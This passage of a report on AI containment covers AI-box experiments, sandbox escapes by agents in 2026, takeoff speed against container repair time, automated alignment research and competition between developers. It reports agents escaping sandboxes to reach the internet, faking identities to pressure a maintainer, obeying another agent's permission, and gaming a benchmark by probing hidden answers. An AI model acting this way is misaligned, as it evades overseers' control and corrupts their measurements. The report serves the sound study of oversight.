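The agents in these cases mostly attacked software, but a contained AI could also try to persuade the person guarding it to let it out. In 2002 Yudkowsky began a series of role-plays to test the common reply that a gatekeeper could simply refuse to release an AI. He played the AI, and a volunteer gatekeeper agreed to exchange typed messages with him for at least two hours. Both volunteers that year let him out. He later reported three more games for larger sums of money, winning one and losing two.

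The games show that a person's confidence in their own refusal is not a reliable safeguard, but they cannot show how often a real gatekeeper would give in. There were only five games, the players chose to take part, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody outside could judge the arguments. Releasing an imaginary AI also has far milder consequences than releasing a real one. But a human played the AI, so the two losses are weak evidence of what a more persuasive system could do.

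In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that existing AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results don't measure how often an AI could persuade a gatekeeper to release it, because a gatekeeper can expect manipulation, follow a fixed rule and consult colleagues, which people deciding whether to donate usually don't do. But they do show that an AI can be more persuasive than people whose job is persuasion without being superhuman in general.

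In AISI's worst case, an agent created false identities to pressure a software project's maintainer into accepting its code, and the maintainer refused. Human judgement succeeded here, but AISI considers the margin narrow in several of its cases.

AI gatekeepers might be no harder to persuade than human ones. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated because the action looked unauthorized, then went ahead after another agent posted permission on the message board. OpenAI concludes that its agents do not consistently distrust goals that other agents pass to them. A developer that used one AI to guard another would first have to fix this.

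### Hardened sandboxes and the California lawsuit

OpenAI has since introduced more isolated sandboxes and stronger barriers between its risky workloads and the internet. It designs them so that one broken component alone cannot allow an escape, and it wants its own models to attack the barriers continuously in simulated tests. It now requires reasoning monitors to run whenever models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools in training or evaluation. After the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI hopes to automate these shutdowns eventually.

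The measures address the right weaknesses, especially the reliance on a single shared service, but they did not end the failures. On 20 September, the Press Trust of India reported, another OpenAI agent got past a restriction on internet access during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. The incident was far smaller than July's, and a quick response is part of good containment, but it shows that the hardened environment still had a gap.

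California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state claims the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than OpenAI had made public or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the number comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

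The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, and it asks for court orders and financial penalties. No court has ruled on the claims. Even if the state loses, the case may reveal details of the 80 incidents, which would give a better idea of how often containment fails than the few cases that companies have chosen to describe.

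In December, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argued that the companies had quickly locked down their systems while their ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind. The delays in the summer's cases support this argument. A developer that misses most failures will overestimate how secure its new sandboxes are.

### What would count as solved

For today's systems, "solved" could mean an engineering standard that outsiders can check. It should include at least these conditions:

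- The container holds the most capable available models with their other safeguards off, while people who did not build it try to make it fail.
- It holds in everyday use, including at contractors, and failures are rare at the number of runs that developers actually carry out.
- When one layer fails, monitors raise an alarm and someone stops the system before it can do serious harm outside.
- Security does not depend on the model's goodwill. In AISI's words, "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

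No developer has shown that it meets this standard. At 30,000 runs a day, even one failure a year would mean a rate of about one in 11 million, about 230 times lower than the rate in Anthropic's review. To establish that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone, a developer would need about 33 million runs without a failure, which would take three years at that pace. Developers could run more tests at once or concentrate on the most dangerous situations, but they would still need to be sure that they noticed every failure.

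OpenAI found that the instructions and supporting software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. If that result carried over to other settings, it would provide much of the improvement needed. But the gain comes from changing what the model tries to do, so it is more alignment than containment, and it would disappear if a system only pretended to cooperate.

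The standard seems achievable for current models. Most of the known failures involved avoidable mistakes, and keepers can use models as capable as the contained one to search for flaws first. The computer scientist John Thickstun made a similar point about the summer's incidents, telling the Associated Press that the abilities that let a model attack a system also let it defend one.

This advantage shrinks when the contained system is far more capable than any model its operators trust. The operators could no longer assume they would find every flaw the system could find, and a clean record with weaker models would be poor evidence that the container would hold this one. To call containment solved for such a system, they would need an argument that the container is secure no matter how capable the system is. Physical isolation with a very narrow output channel comes closest, but people would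 still have to act safely on the system's answers.

Fewer failures would also be tolerable with more capable systems. Hugging Face could rebuild its machines, and OpenAI could switch off the model responsible. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure and form networks that are hard to contain. One such escape could be permanent, so even a rate of one in 11 million might be too high.

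## How takeoff speed decides whether containment holds

Any container for a capable AI will probably need repairs, so its safety depends on two lengths of time. The holding time is how long the container stays secure against the AI inside it. The repair time is how long people need to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. Containment lasts only while the holding time is longer than the repair time, because people can then fix each flaw before the AI uses it to escape.

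In July 2026, OpenAI failed on a small scale to fix its sandbox before its agents escaped again. They were back on the internet the day the company finished rebuilding the service they had crashed. OpenAI thought it was dealing with an outage, so it was not really trying to repair the containment, but misunderstanding a flaw leaves it open just as working too slowly does.

As an AI becomes more capable, the holding time tends to fall, because the AI finds flaws sooner and finds some that weaker systems missed. The repair time doesn't fall automatically, since people still have to notice the problem, agree on a change and check that it works. *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) describes a similar race, in which society must develop safety measures before anyone develops superintelligence. That race happens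 once, while the race between holding and repair starts again with every flaw and every stronger system.

AI could also help with the repairs. Chan and colleagues think that in mostly digital fields such as cybersecurity, threats and defences could both move at the speed of AI, though human organizations might still slow the defenders down. Ord is less hopeful and expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. A trusted AI might find a flaw in the containment and write a fix within hours, which would probably shorten repairs. Operators would still need time to decide whether to rely on the fix, and they would have to be especially careful if the contained system wrote it.

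### A two-month repair

The worked example of a tenfold acceleration in 17 months shows how much an AI can change during a repair. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later one 76% as long as the last, the time needed for n doublings is

t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.76ⁿ) / (1 − 0.76) = 18.75 × (1 − 0.76ⁿ) months

and the number of doublings by month t is

n = ln(1 − t/18.75) / ln 0.76

This gives 0.41 doublings by month 2, a growth factor of about 1.3 (2^0.41). There have been 5.86 doublings by month 15 and 8.64 by month 17. Those two months therefore add 2.78 doublings, a growth factor of about 7 (2^2.78).

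| Repair begins | Repair ends | Doublings during the repair | Software quality multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Month 2 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Month 5 | Month 7 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Month 10 | Month 12 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Month 15 | Month 17 | 2.8 | 7 |

The last row is sensitive to rounding. Using 76.3% instead of 76% changes it to 2.6 doublings and a factor of 6, which doesn't affect the argument.

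The repair team takes the same time in every row. To keep the AI from gaining more during a repair than it did at the start, the team would have to finish a repair started at month 15 in 12 days, and one started at month 17 in under six days. Halving the repair time to one month delays the point at which the AI makes a sevenfold gain during a single repair by only about two months, from month 15 to about month 17.

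This problem comes from acceleration more than from growth itself. If the returns to research effort were exactly 1, every doubling would take 4.5 months, and the AI would improve by a factor of about 1.4 during a two-month repair at any point in the takeoff. If returns were below 1, each doubling would take longer than the last, so repairs would get easier over time.

However, software quality does not measure the ability to escape, so a sevenfold gain does not simply divide the holding time by seven. If the whole gain is in efficiency, the same hardware can run seven copies of a system instead of one. The copies might find a flaw up to seven times as fast, but the box would remain secure if it had no flaw that such a system could find. If the gain is in capability, the new system might notice a kind of flaw that no number of older ones would have found, and the holding time could drop from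 years to hours.

Most of the equations describe the first case. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and considers it something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research to make itself more intelligent. So the curve is a poor guide to when a particular box would fail. The holding time might hardly change over several doublings and then drop sharply.

### Vinge's faster mind

Vinge thought that speed alone would defeat confinement, which he called "intrinsically impractical". The prisoner in his thought experiment thinks a million times faster than its masters but need not be more intelligent. Vinge called this weak superhumanity, and he expected the prisoner to need some years of its own time to devise the advice that would free it.

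At that speed, a year of thought takes 32 seconds. Five years would pass in less than three minutes of outside time, and a two-month repair would last about 170,000 years for the confined mind. Vinge added that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, so it might not survive until the repair was finished, but it would have had tens of thousands of years to look for a way out.

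A narrow channel offers more protection against a fast-thinking AI than Vinge allows. An AI limited to 20 yes-or-no answers on a fixed schedule can't send more by thinking faster, and it learns about its gatekeepers only as quickly as they reply. If it thinks about a million times faster than they do, a one-minute wait for a reply gives it almost two years of thinking time, but it can't try more approaches per day than a slow thinker could. It can use that time to choose each answer very carefully, though, and a well-chosen answer is dangerous if people act on it without being able to check it.

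Vinge's argument is therefore most convincing when the AI can examine its box from the inside at its own pace, as in a software sandbox, and when its keepers follow advice they do not understand. It is less convincing when the AI can get out only through a slow exchange with people who follow fixed rules. The figure of a million is also an assumption. If all nine doublings in the 17-month example went into making one mind faster, it would think about 500 times as fast as before, and a two-month repair would still give it the equivalent of 85 years to plan an escape.

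Vinge thought speed was a lesser danger than strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind that he expected to be profoundly different from a merely faster one. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's experience. This example slightly weakens his own argument about confinement, because a fast mind of ordinary ability might also never find certain ways out. A slow channel would still limit what a better mind could send, but its keepers would have far more trouble recognizing a harmful answer.

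### Jumps between generations

The growth curve is smooth, but developers improve their largest models in rounds. If the generation time has a minimum, as Ord expects, the main model will stay the same between rounds, although developers may still improve the tools around it. People can use these intervals to test and strengthen the box. If an interval is longer than the repair time, they can finish at least one repair before the next system arrives.

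But during that interval, they can test the box only against the current system. The table shows four ways for software quality to rise 64-fold in a year.

| Generations a year | Time between generations | Gain per generation | Two-month repairs that fit in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 month | 1.4 times | None |
| 4 | 3 months | 2.8 times | 1 |
| 2 | 6 months | 8 times | 3 |
| 1 | 12 months | 64 times | 6 |

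Progress over the year is equally fast in all four cases. If a new generation arrives every month, people have no time to complete a repair before the next one, but each new system is only slightly better than the one they tested. If one arrives every year, they have time for six repairs, but the box then has to hold a system 64 times as good as any it has held before. Ord makes the same point about society as a whole, arguing that larger jumps between models would remove the opportunity to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power.

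A developer would thus need generations that are far enough apart in time to allow repairs to the box, and similar enough in capability for the box to hold the next one. Suppose that a box that reliably held one system would also hold a successor half a doubling better, or about 1.4 times as good, but could not be trusted beyond that. This margin is only an illustration, since nobody has measured one. If repairs took two months, the developer could safely introduce six generations a year, and the last would be eight times as good as the system it started with. If repairs took one month, it could introduce twelve, and the last would be 64 times as good. Waiting longer and then making a larger jump would not help, because the jump would exceed the margin.

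Developers can partly make up for a jump in capability by giving the current system unfair advantages in the tests. They might run 64 copies of it, switch off its other safeguards and give it details of the container's design. This imitates a gain in efficiency fairly well, but all 64 copies may miss a flaw that a single, more capable system would find. A failed test therefore shows that the container is inadequate, while a pass is much weaker evidence that it will hold the next generation.

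The current system may also help build its successor. Ord and Chan et al. both warn that a misaligned AI could corrupt its successors. The box would then have to hold a stronger system with goals its predecessor had chosen.

Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for the later stage in which models learn from checkable answers. Outsiders could compare these times with how long the companies take to fix their containers. They would also need to know how much models improve with each generation, since even a long generation may produce a large improvement.

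### Limiting the takeoff or containing the result

Developers can slow the AI down instead of trying to repair the box faster. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) separate these two approaches with a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how an accident could happen. The unwanted outcome is at the top, with the events that could cause it branching out below. An AND gate means the outcome requires all the events directly beneath it, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

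At the top of their tree is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. It requires six conditions together:

- Superintelligence through recursive self-improvement is possible.
- People build an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

This kind of catastrophe requires all six conditions, so preventing any one of them would prevent it. Either containment or alignment would therefore be enough if it worked perfectly.

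Barrett and Baum use "containment" more broadly than most writers, to mean any measure that stops a superintelligence from gaining enough power to dominate the world. This covers limits on the takeoff as well as boxing, which they call confinement. They are inconsistent about how containment fails. They first write that it fails if either the takeoff limits or containment of the superintelligence fails, but in the next sentence they require both a successful takeoff and an uncontained superintelligence.

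If takeoff limits had a 30% chance of failing and the box had an independent 40% chance, an AND gate would give a 12% chance of overall failure and an OR gate would give 58%. The gate must be AND under Barrett and Baum's definition, because a superintelligence that stays in the box has not gained power over the world, and if the limits work there is no superintelligence to escape. The gates below it are OR gates.

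| What fails | Gate | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Containment in the broad sense | AND | Takeoff limits fail, and containment of the result fails |
| Takeoff limits | OR | Limits on a hard takeoff fail, or limits on a soft takeoff fail |
| Containment of the result | OR | The developer uses no containment, or the superintelligence escapes from it |

A hard takeoff here means one too fast for people to intervene, and a soft takeoff means one that leaves them time. Either can come from more hardware, better hardware or better software, so limits have to cover all three. Even a perfect containment method is useless if developers don't use it. They might not use it because they lack the means to contain the system, expect containment to fail, or want the AI to gain power.

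The 12% figure is too optimistic because the two protections are not independent. If a takeoff exceeds its limits, containment has to hold a stronger system. An AI that escapes can also get past the limits. Barrett and Baum mention the argument that an AI able to reach more hardware than its designers intended could probably reach much of the world's hardware at once. If so, a cap on computing power works only while the AI is contained.

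Barrett and Baum did not put probabilities on the tree. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) reports that differences in expert judgement can greatly change the estimated risk. It concludes that the best strength of confinement depends on the balance of risk parameters that experts dispute, so a developer cannot use the tree alone to decide how strict to be.

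Freezing computing power at today's level would not slow the explosion in the 17-month example, which already assumes that hardware stays fixed. In Ord's version of the growth equation, the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to C^λ × A^(λ−β), where C is the amount of compute. To keep that growth rate constant as A rises, a developer has to divide C by 2^(1−1/r) each time A doubles. With the example's r of about 1.39, this means cutting compute by about 18% per doubling, which would leave less than a fifth of it after nine doublings. For values of r between 1.2 and 1.9, the cut per doubling ranges from 11% to 28%. Smaller cuts would be enough if compute for experiments were in short supply.

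A cap on capability gain is more direct. Ord lists monthly speed limits and enforced pauses at particular capability levels among possible restrictions, and Chan and colleagues also propose limiting how far capabilities may rise within a given period. If software quality were held to a 17% gain per month, it would take about 4.5 months to double. The AI would then improve by a factor of only 1.4 during each two-month repair, and nine doublings would take about 40 months instead of 17.

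Such a cap needs an agreed measure of capability, which researchers still lack. It also needs a limit on how much each generation can improve. Otherwise a developer could introduce a model two and a half times as good every six months and still keep to a monthly average of 17%. An enforced pause avoids part of the measurement problem if it lasts until people finish a repair. But the AI can still use the flaw if the developer leaves the system running, so the pause has to include switching it off, which a company may be reluctant to do if its rivals keep going.

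### Small failures and growing reliance

People who favour a gradual takeoff often argue that it lets developers learn from small failures. The number of chances to learn depends heavily on speed. If each doubling took 4.5 months, nine doublings would leave time for 20 consecutive two-month repairs. The accelerating curve leaves time for eight, and a two-month takeoff would leave time for one.

But a developer learns from a failure only if it notices the failure and takes it seriously. One OpenAI team saw agents on the internet in late May 2026, but the company did not act on the problem until July. Barrett and Baum's 2017 survey cites research on near misses that helps explain such lapses. After a near miss, people tend to think a future disaster more likely if they see the event as a disaster that almost happened, and less likely if they see it as one that did not happen. A string of minor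 escapes could make a developer more careful or more complacent.

Small failures are also a biased sample, because they show only the flaws that weak systems can find. Repairing those flaws leaves the ones that only stronger systems would find. The lessons are still useful because many failures so far came from wrong settings and poor monitoring, which would matter just as much with a stronger system. Fixing these problems would at least force that system to look for flaws that are harder to find.

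The opposing argument is that a gradual rise makes people dependent on the AI before it becomes dangerous. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research, but the company could probably isolate the model and carry on more slowly. If an AI led 90% of the research, isolating it would stop nearly everything, perhaps including work on the box. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunities and expertise needed to find and fix problems. The repair time would then grow while the holding time shrank, making the situation worse than in the two-month example.

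Developers stopped some evaluations and training after the incidents of 2026, so they were still willing to accept some disruption for safety. This is weak evidence about what they would do later, because halting a test for a few weeks is far less disruptive than isolating a system that runs most of the company. A sudden takeoff would avoid much of this dependence, because customers and staff would have had little time to build their work around the new system.

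A gradual takeoff still seems better for containment, because developers can choose to limit their dependence on AI but cannot make up for the repair time lost in a sudden takeoff. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection, for certain tests and uses of automated research systems. This rule would be easiest to introduce early, before companies had built their work around open access. Developers could also have staff practise repairing the container without AI help every year, to see whether repairs were taking longer.

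## What can be gained from a contained AI

Even if containment works, the developer is left with an AI that nobody dares to release. *Superintelligence 13* asks what people would do with a bad AI once they had it under control. The usual answer is that containment gives developers time to build an AI that would not need a box. Babcock and colleagues also see containment as a stopgap. From experience with software, they expect that developers are very unlikely to get such an AI right on the first attempt, and a box lets them survive the failures.

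A year of containment is only as valuable as the alignment work done during it. People can do that work by testing the contained AI, examining its internal workings, retraining it and testing it again. This leaves the judgement to humans, but it proceeds at a human pace, which would probably be too slow in a sudden takeoff. Many people therefore hope that the AI itself will do the research, since an AI able to drive an intelligence explosion should also be able to do alignment research very quickly.

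### Asking the AI for alignment research

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, set out this plan in order to criticize it. They treat AI progress as a sequence of agents. Agent N works with human researchers on how to align Agent N+1, which later does the same for Agent N+2. Their version does not depend on a box, but a contained version would go roughly like this:

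1. Developers keep Agent N in the box and ask it for alignment research, such as a training method or a test for hidden goals.
2. People check the result.
3. They use it to train Agent N+1, then combine all the evidence into an estimate of how likely Agent N+1 is to be scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
4. If the estimate is low enough, Agent N+1 takes over as the researcher and the process starts again.

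This plan is attractive because nobody has to know in advance how to align a superintelligence. If each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, the current one may always be able to work out the next step. But the first agent must not be scheming, or it could sabotage the research from the start.

A wrong but plausible answer can get through at step 2 if the reviewers miss the mistake. A wrong conclusion can also get through at step 3 even when every result is correct, because people may misjudge what the results add up to. Step 4 then puts a misaligned agent in charge of the next round of research. If each round had a 95% chance of reaching the right verdict, all ten of ten rounds would be right only about 60% of the time.

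The box does not protect against this kind of failure. The AI is supposed to send out research, so a bad answer leaves through what Lampson called a legitimate channel, with the keepers' approval.

### Nine agents and a measurable problem

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested whether AI agents can do alignment research when the results are easy to grade. They chose weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise an AI more capable than themselves. The agents tried to maximize the performance gap recovered (PGR):

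PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the one the strong model reaches after training on correct answers. The PGR is 0.75 if the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the best possible score is 80%.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in separate sandboxes and shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

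The agents' methods did not always work outside the setting in which they were developed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. A single trial is weak evidence of failure, but the result fits the agents' general tendency to exploit quirks of the models and data they were working with.

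The agents also exploited the test. On the mathematics problems, one agent ignored the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to work out the hidden answers. The researchers disqualified these entries, but they had not foreseen any of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after the test was patched. Some of the shortcuts also worked on harder or unfamiliar problems that the researchers had held back, so success on unseen data does not prove that a method is sound.

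### Ten alignment failures

Weak-to-strong supervision is only an analogy for the alignment problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents ten actual failures to fix, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

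For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much the new method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined these results using a geometric mean, which is low if a method does poorly on any one benchmark. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

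For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the comparison rather favored the agents, because they could test and revise their ideas, while the humans submitted proposals without trying them out. The agents' result was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is.

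Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), however, found that people still play a pivotal role when they work with research agents, particularly in coming up with ideas. The difference may be due to the task, since *Aligning Autoresearch* studied the creation of benchmarks, whereas Chen and his co-authors gave their agents existing ones. Human guidance may add much more before success has been defined than after.

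The experiment closest to the step-by-step plan used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on Epoch's capability index (158 against 156). Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best brought the early model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is evidence that a weaker model can help align a stronger one. But the early model had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet was trying to raise the model's score on that same audit.

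In a trial on sycophancy, removing the agents' internet access made no detectable difference, but skipping the initial review of earlier research lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. An AI with a stored library might therefore be able to do this kind of work offline. Removing the forum lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1%, so a strict container might reduce performance by stopping the agents from exchanging messages. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, so these results are only suggestive.

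### From scores to judgements

These successes carry over to new tests of the same failures and to somewhat larger models. There is much less reason to expect them to carry over to research that is hard to grade. An agent cannot improve its score on a failure that nobody has noticed or built a benchmark for. Some failures may appear only when an AI works for days at a time, so an agent could not test hundreds of remedies for them. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer would surely do during an intelligence explosion.

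Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the agents that cheated reran the same method to get a better score by chance. The agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is a poor guide to how much an agent that did try could cheat without being caught.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. An AI trained on human approval learns to produce work that people approve of, so its remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Some will be mistakes no human would make. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model under examination that it is being tested for scheming.

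Evidence from several papers is also hard to combine, because the papers may share an error. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new agent is scheming, and ten papers then all conclude that it is trustworthy. Each paper was certain to clear a trustworthy agent and had a 50% chance of clearing a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the chance that the agent is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that would have led them to clear any agent. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, even though nobody has found an error in any of the papers. These numbers are invented, but some dependence is likely, because copies of one AI share their training and therefore many of their blind spots.

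Science usually recovers from its mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through an aether, until later experiments and theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and his co-authors doubt that alignment research can rely on recovering in the same way, because researchers might discover a mistaken verdict through the release of a misaligned AI.

Containment provides a partial answer, because developers who keep Agent N+1 in a box as well may discover their mistake while the damage is still fairly small. This works only if the box can hold a stronger system and that system misbehaves where people can see it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, points out that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers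 had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A system that behaves well in the box therefore gives developers only weak evidence that it will do so outside.

AI might eventually help with the judging. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to evaluate fuzzy research, but the mixed results on coding and the failure at production scale suggest that current methods are not good enough. Another approach is to break a hard question into parts that people can judge, for instance by having two AIs debate it. Some of the parts will still be hard to judge, and existing schemes cannot satisfactorily recombine correlated answers. Chan and colleagues also consider reliable oversight of AI by AI an unsolved problem.

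### When checking is easier than producing

Supporters of the plan reply that people only have to check the research, which is often much easier than doing it. So far, Wen and colleagues have understood and verified the agents' methods in far less time than they would have needed to come up with them.

A formal proof is the clearest case. Suppose a contained AI claimed to have proved Goldbach's conjecture and wrote the proof in a language that a computer can check. A fairly simple program could verify every step, however intelligent the AI was and whatever its reasons for writing the proof. People would still have to check that the formal statement was Goldbach's conjecture, but that is far easier than finding a proof. A proof in ordinary prose is much less secure, since current models sometimes write convincing but false proofs.

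The claim that a successor is trustworthy has no comparable check. Nobody has formally defined "trustworthy" here. The evidence comes from tests, but the claim is about untested situations, including ones in which the successor knows it could misbehave without being caught. Checking the claim takes almost as much judgement as making it, and a reviewer could confirm that all the experiments were carried out correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

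Showing that a successor is untrustworthy is easier than showing that it is trustworthy, because one clear case of deception may be enough. Developers could therefore get a lot of useful work from a contained AI without trusting it, by asking for formal proofs, flaws in the container's software and examples of the successor misbehaving, each of which they could verify separately. A report of no flaws or misbehavior would not be reassuring, though, because a hostile AI might withhold the worst examples.

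### The last alignment work that people do

Conitzer thinks that fully automated alignment research is a contradiction in terms. People have to build the automated aligner, and that is the last alignment work they do. Once they step back, the combined system is either aligned or it isn't, and they have no further chance to correct it. He allows one possible exception, a system that could consult faithful simulations of human beings, but nobody can build one. He calls relying on an automated aligner a "Hail Mary", though he thinks it is better than nothing if developers are going to start an intelligence explosion anyway.

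This is a strong argument against a process that runs without people. It is weaker against a contained AI whose keepers review its work before every new generation, because they can still reject an answer or stop. But this only helps if they review the work properly, and companies already read very little of what their agents do. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of these, or at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Those readers are looking for misbehaviour rather than checking research results, but people reviewing the research thoroughly would face the same volume of material. Their review would also be slow, and Claude already spends around 80% of the time in its working sessions at Anthropic waiting for a person to respond.

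Unlimited time for review would help only while people could understand what they were reading. Conitzer describes three levels of AI that might come out of an intelligence explosion. The lowest is a much stronger version of today's systems. It proves theorems and breaks into computers far more easily, but mostly stays in the digital world. People could check many of its outputs with existing tools, but even at this level they would struggle to check its fuzzy judgements.

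At the middle level, the AI can also act directly in the physical world, running robot factories or launching space probes, but it still reasons in terms people can understand. If contained, it would have to hand over its designs for others to build. Given enough time, reviewers could follow the reasoning behind a design and build a small version first, so the main danger would be that people are too impatient to do these checks properly.

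At the highest level, the AI thinks with concepts that people do not have. Conitzer compares people to a dog whose owner is deciding whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk first, but it has no useful opinion about the move. People might similarly be able to judge a few small matters. They could even run a program to check one of the AI's formal proofs without understanding what the result would make possible.

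Conitzer adds that an AI like this could change the world without acting on it directly. He mentions the film *Contact*, in which people build a machine from plans sent by aliens without understanding the science behind it. Similarly, a contained AI at this level could stay in its box while its keepers carried out its plans.

Nobody has worked out which level an explosion would reach, or how people in a laboratory could tell that an AI is approaching the highest one. Developers who hope to get alignment research from a contained AI would need to get it while they can still follow the AI's reasoning, and stop making the AI more capable before they lose that ability.

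## Whether containment survives competition between developers

When one developer stops, or keeps its AI in a box, its rivals don't have to do the same. If a rival runs the same self-improvement process without a container, the rival's system can reach the rest of the world even if the first developer's box holds. Caution also holds the first developer back, because its AI works more slowly through restricted channels, its staff have to break off to make repairs, and it earns nothing from a model it can't release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down for safety is a competitive disadvantage.

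### Conitzer's game

Some people describe this situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Participants at the FAR.AI workshop disagreed about whether the label fits, so Conitzer built a small model to find out when it does.

Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the player who starts and nothing to the other, but it does the same expected damage to both. Conitzer writes this damage as r, but this report uses d to avoid confusion with the returns to research effort. Expected damage is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, so a 10% chance of losing 7.5 times the benefit gives a d of 3/4.

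The result depends on d and on whether a second process adds to the danger of the first. The table gives one player's payoffs.

| Risk | d | Both start | This player alone starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up | any | 1 − 2d | 1 − d | −d | 0 |
| Adds up | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Adds up | 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| Adds up | 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
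| Shared | any | 1 − d | 1 − d | −d | 0 |
| Shared | 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When the risks add together, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − d, whatever the rival does. If d is 1/4, both players start and both gain. If d is 3/4, both still start, but each loses 1/2, when they would have lost nothing if neither had started. This is a true Prisoner's Dilemma, and it occurs whenever d is between 1/2 and 1. If d is 3/2, starting hurts the player who starts, so neither has a reason to do it.

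The shared case assumes that either every such process ends in disaster or none does, so a second one adds no danger. At 3/2, the best choice depends on the rival. If the rival holds back, the player should too, because zero is better than −1/2. If the rival has started, the player does better to start as well, losing 1/2 instead of 3/2. Both holding back and both starting are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither player would want to change their choice alone. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, a kind of coordination game.

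Conitzer compares the players to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles. If the house is flammable, one neighbour's candles are enough to burn it down, so once one neighbour lights them, the other might as well do the same. Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the bad equilibrium, where both light candles. He suggests that people could drift into it through habit if they had always lit small, harmless candles and then only large ones were on sale. AI companies may likewise expect one another to push ahead because they always have.

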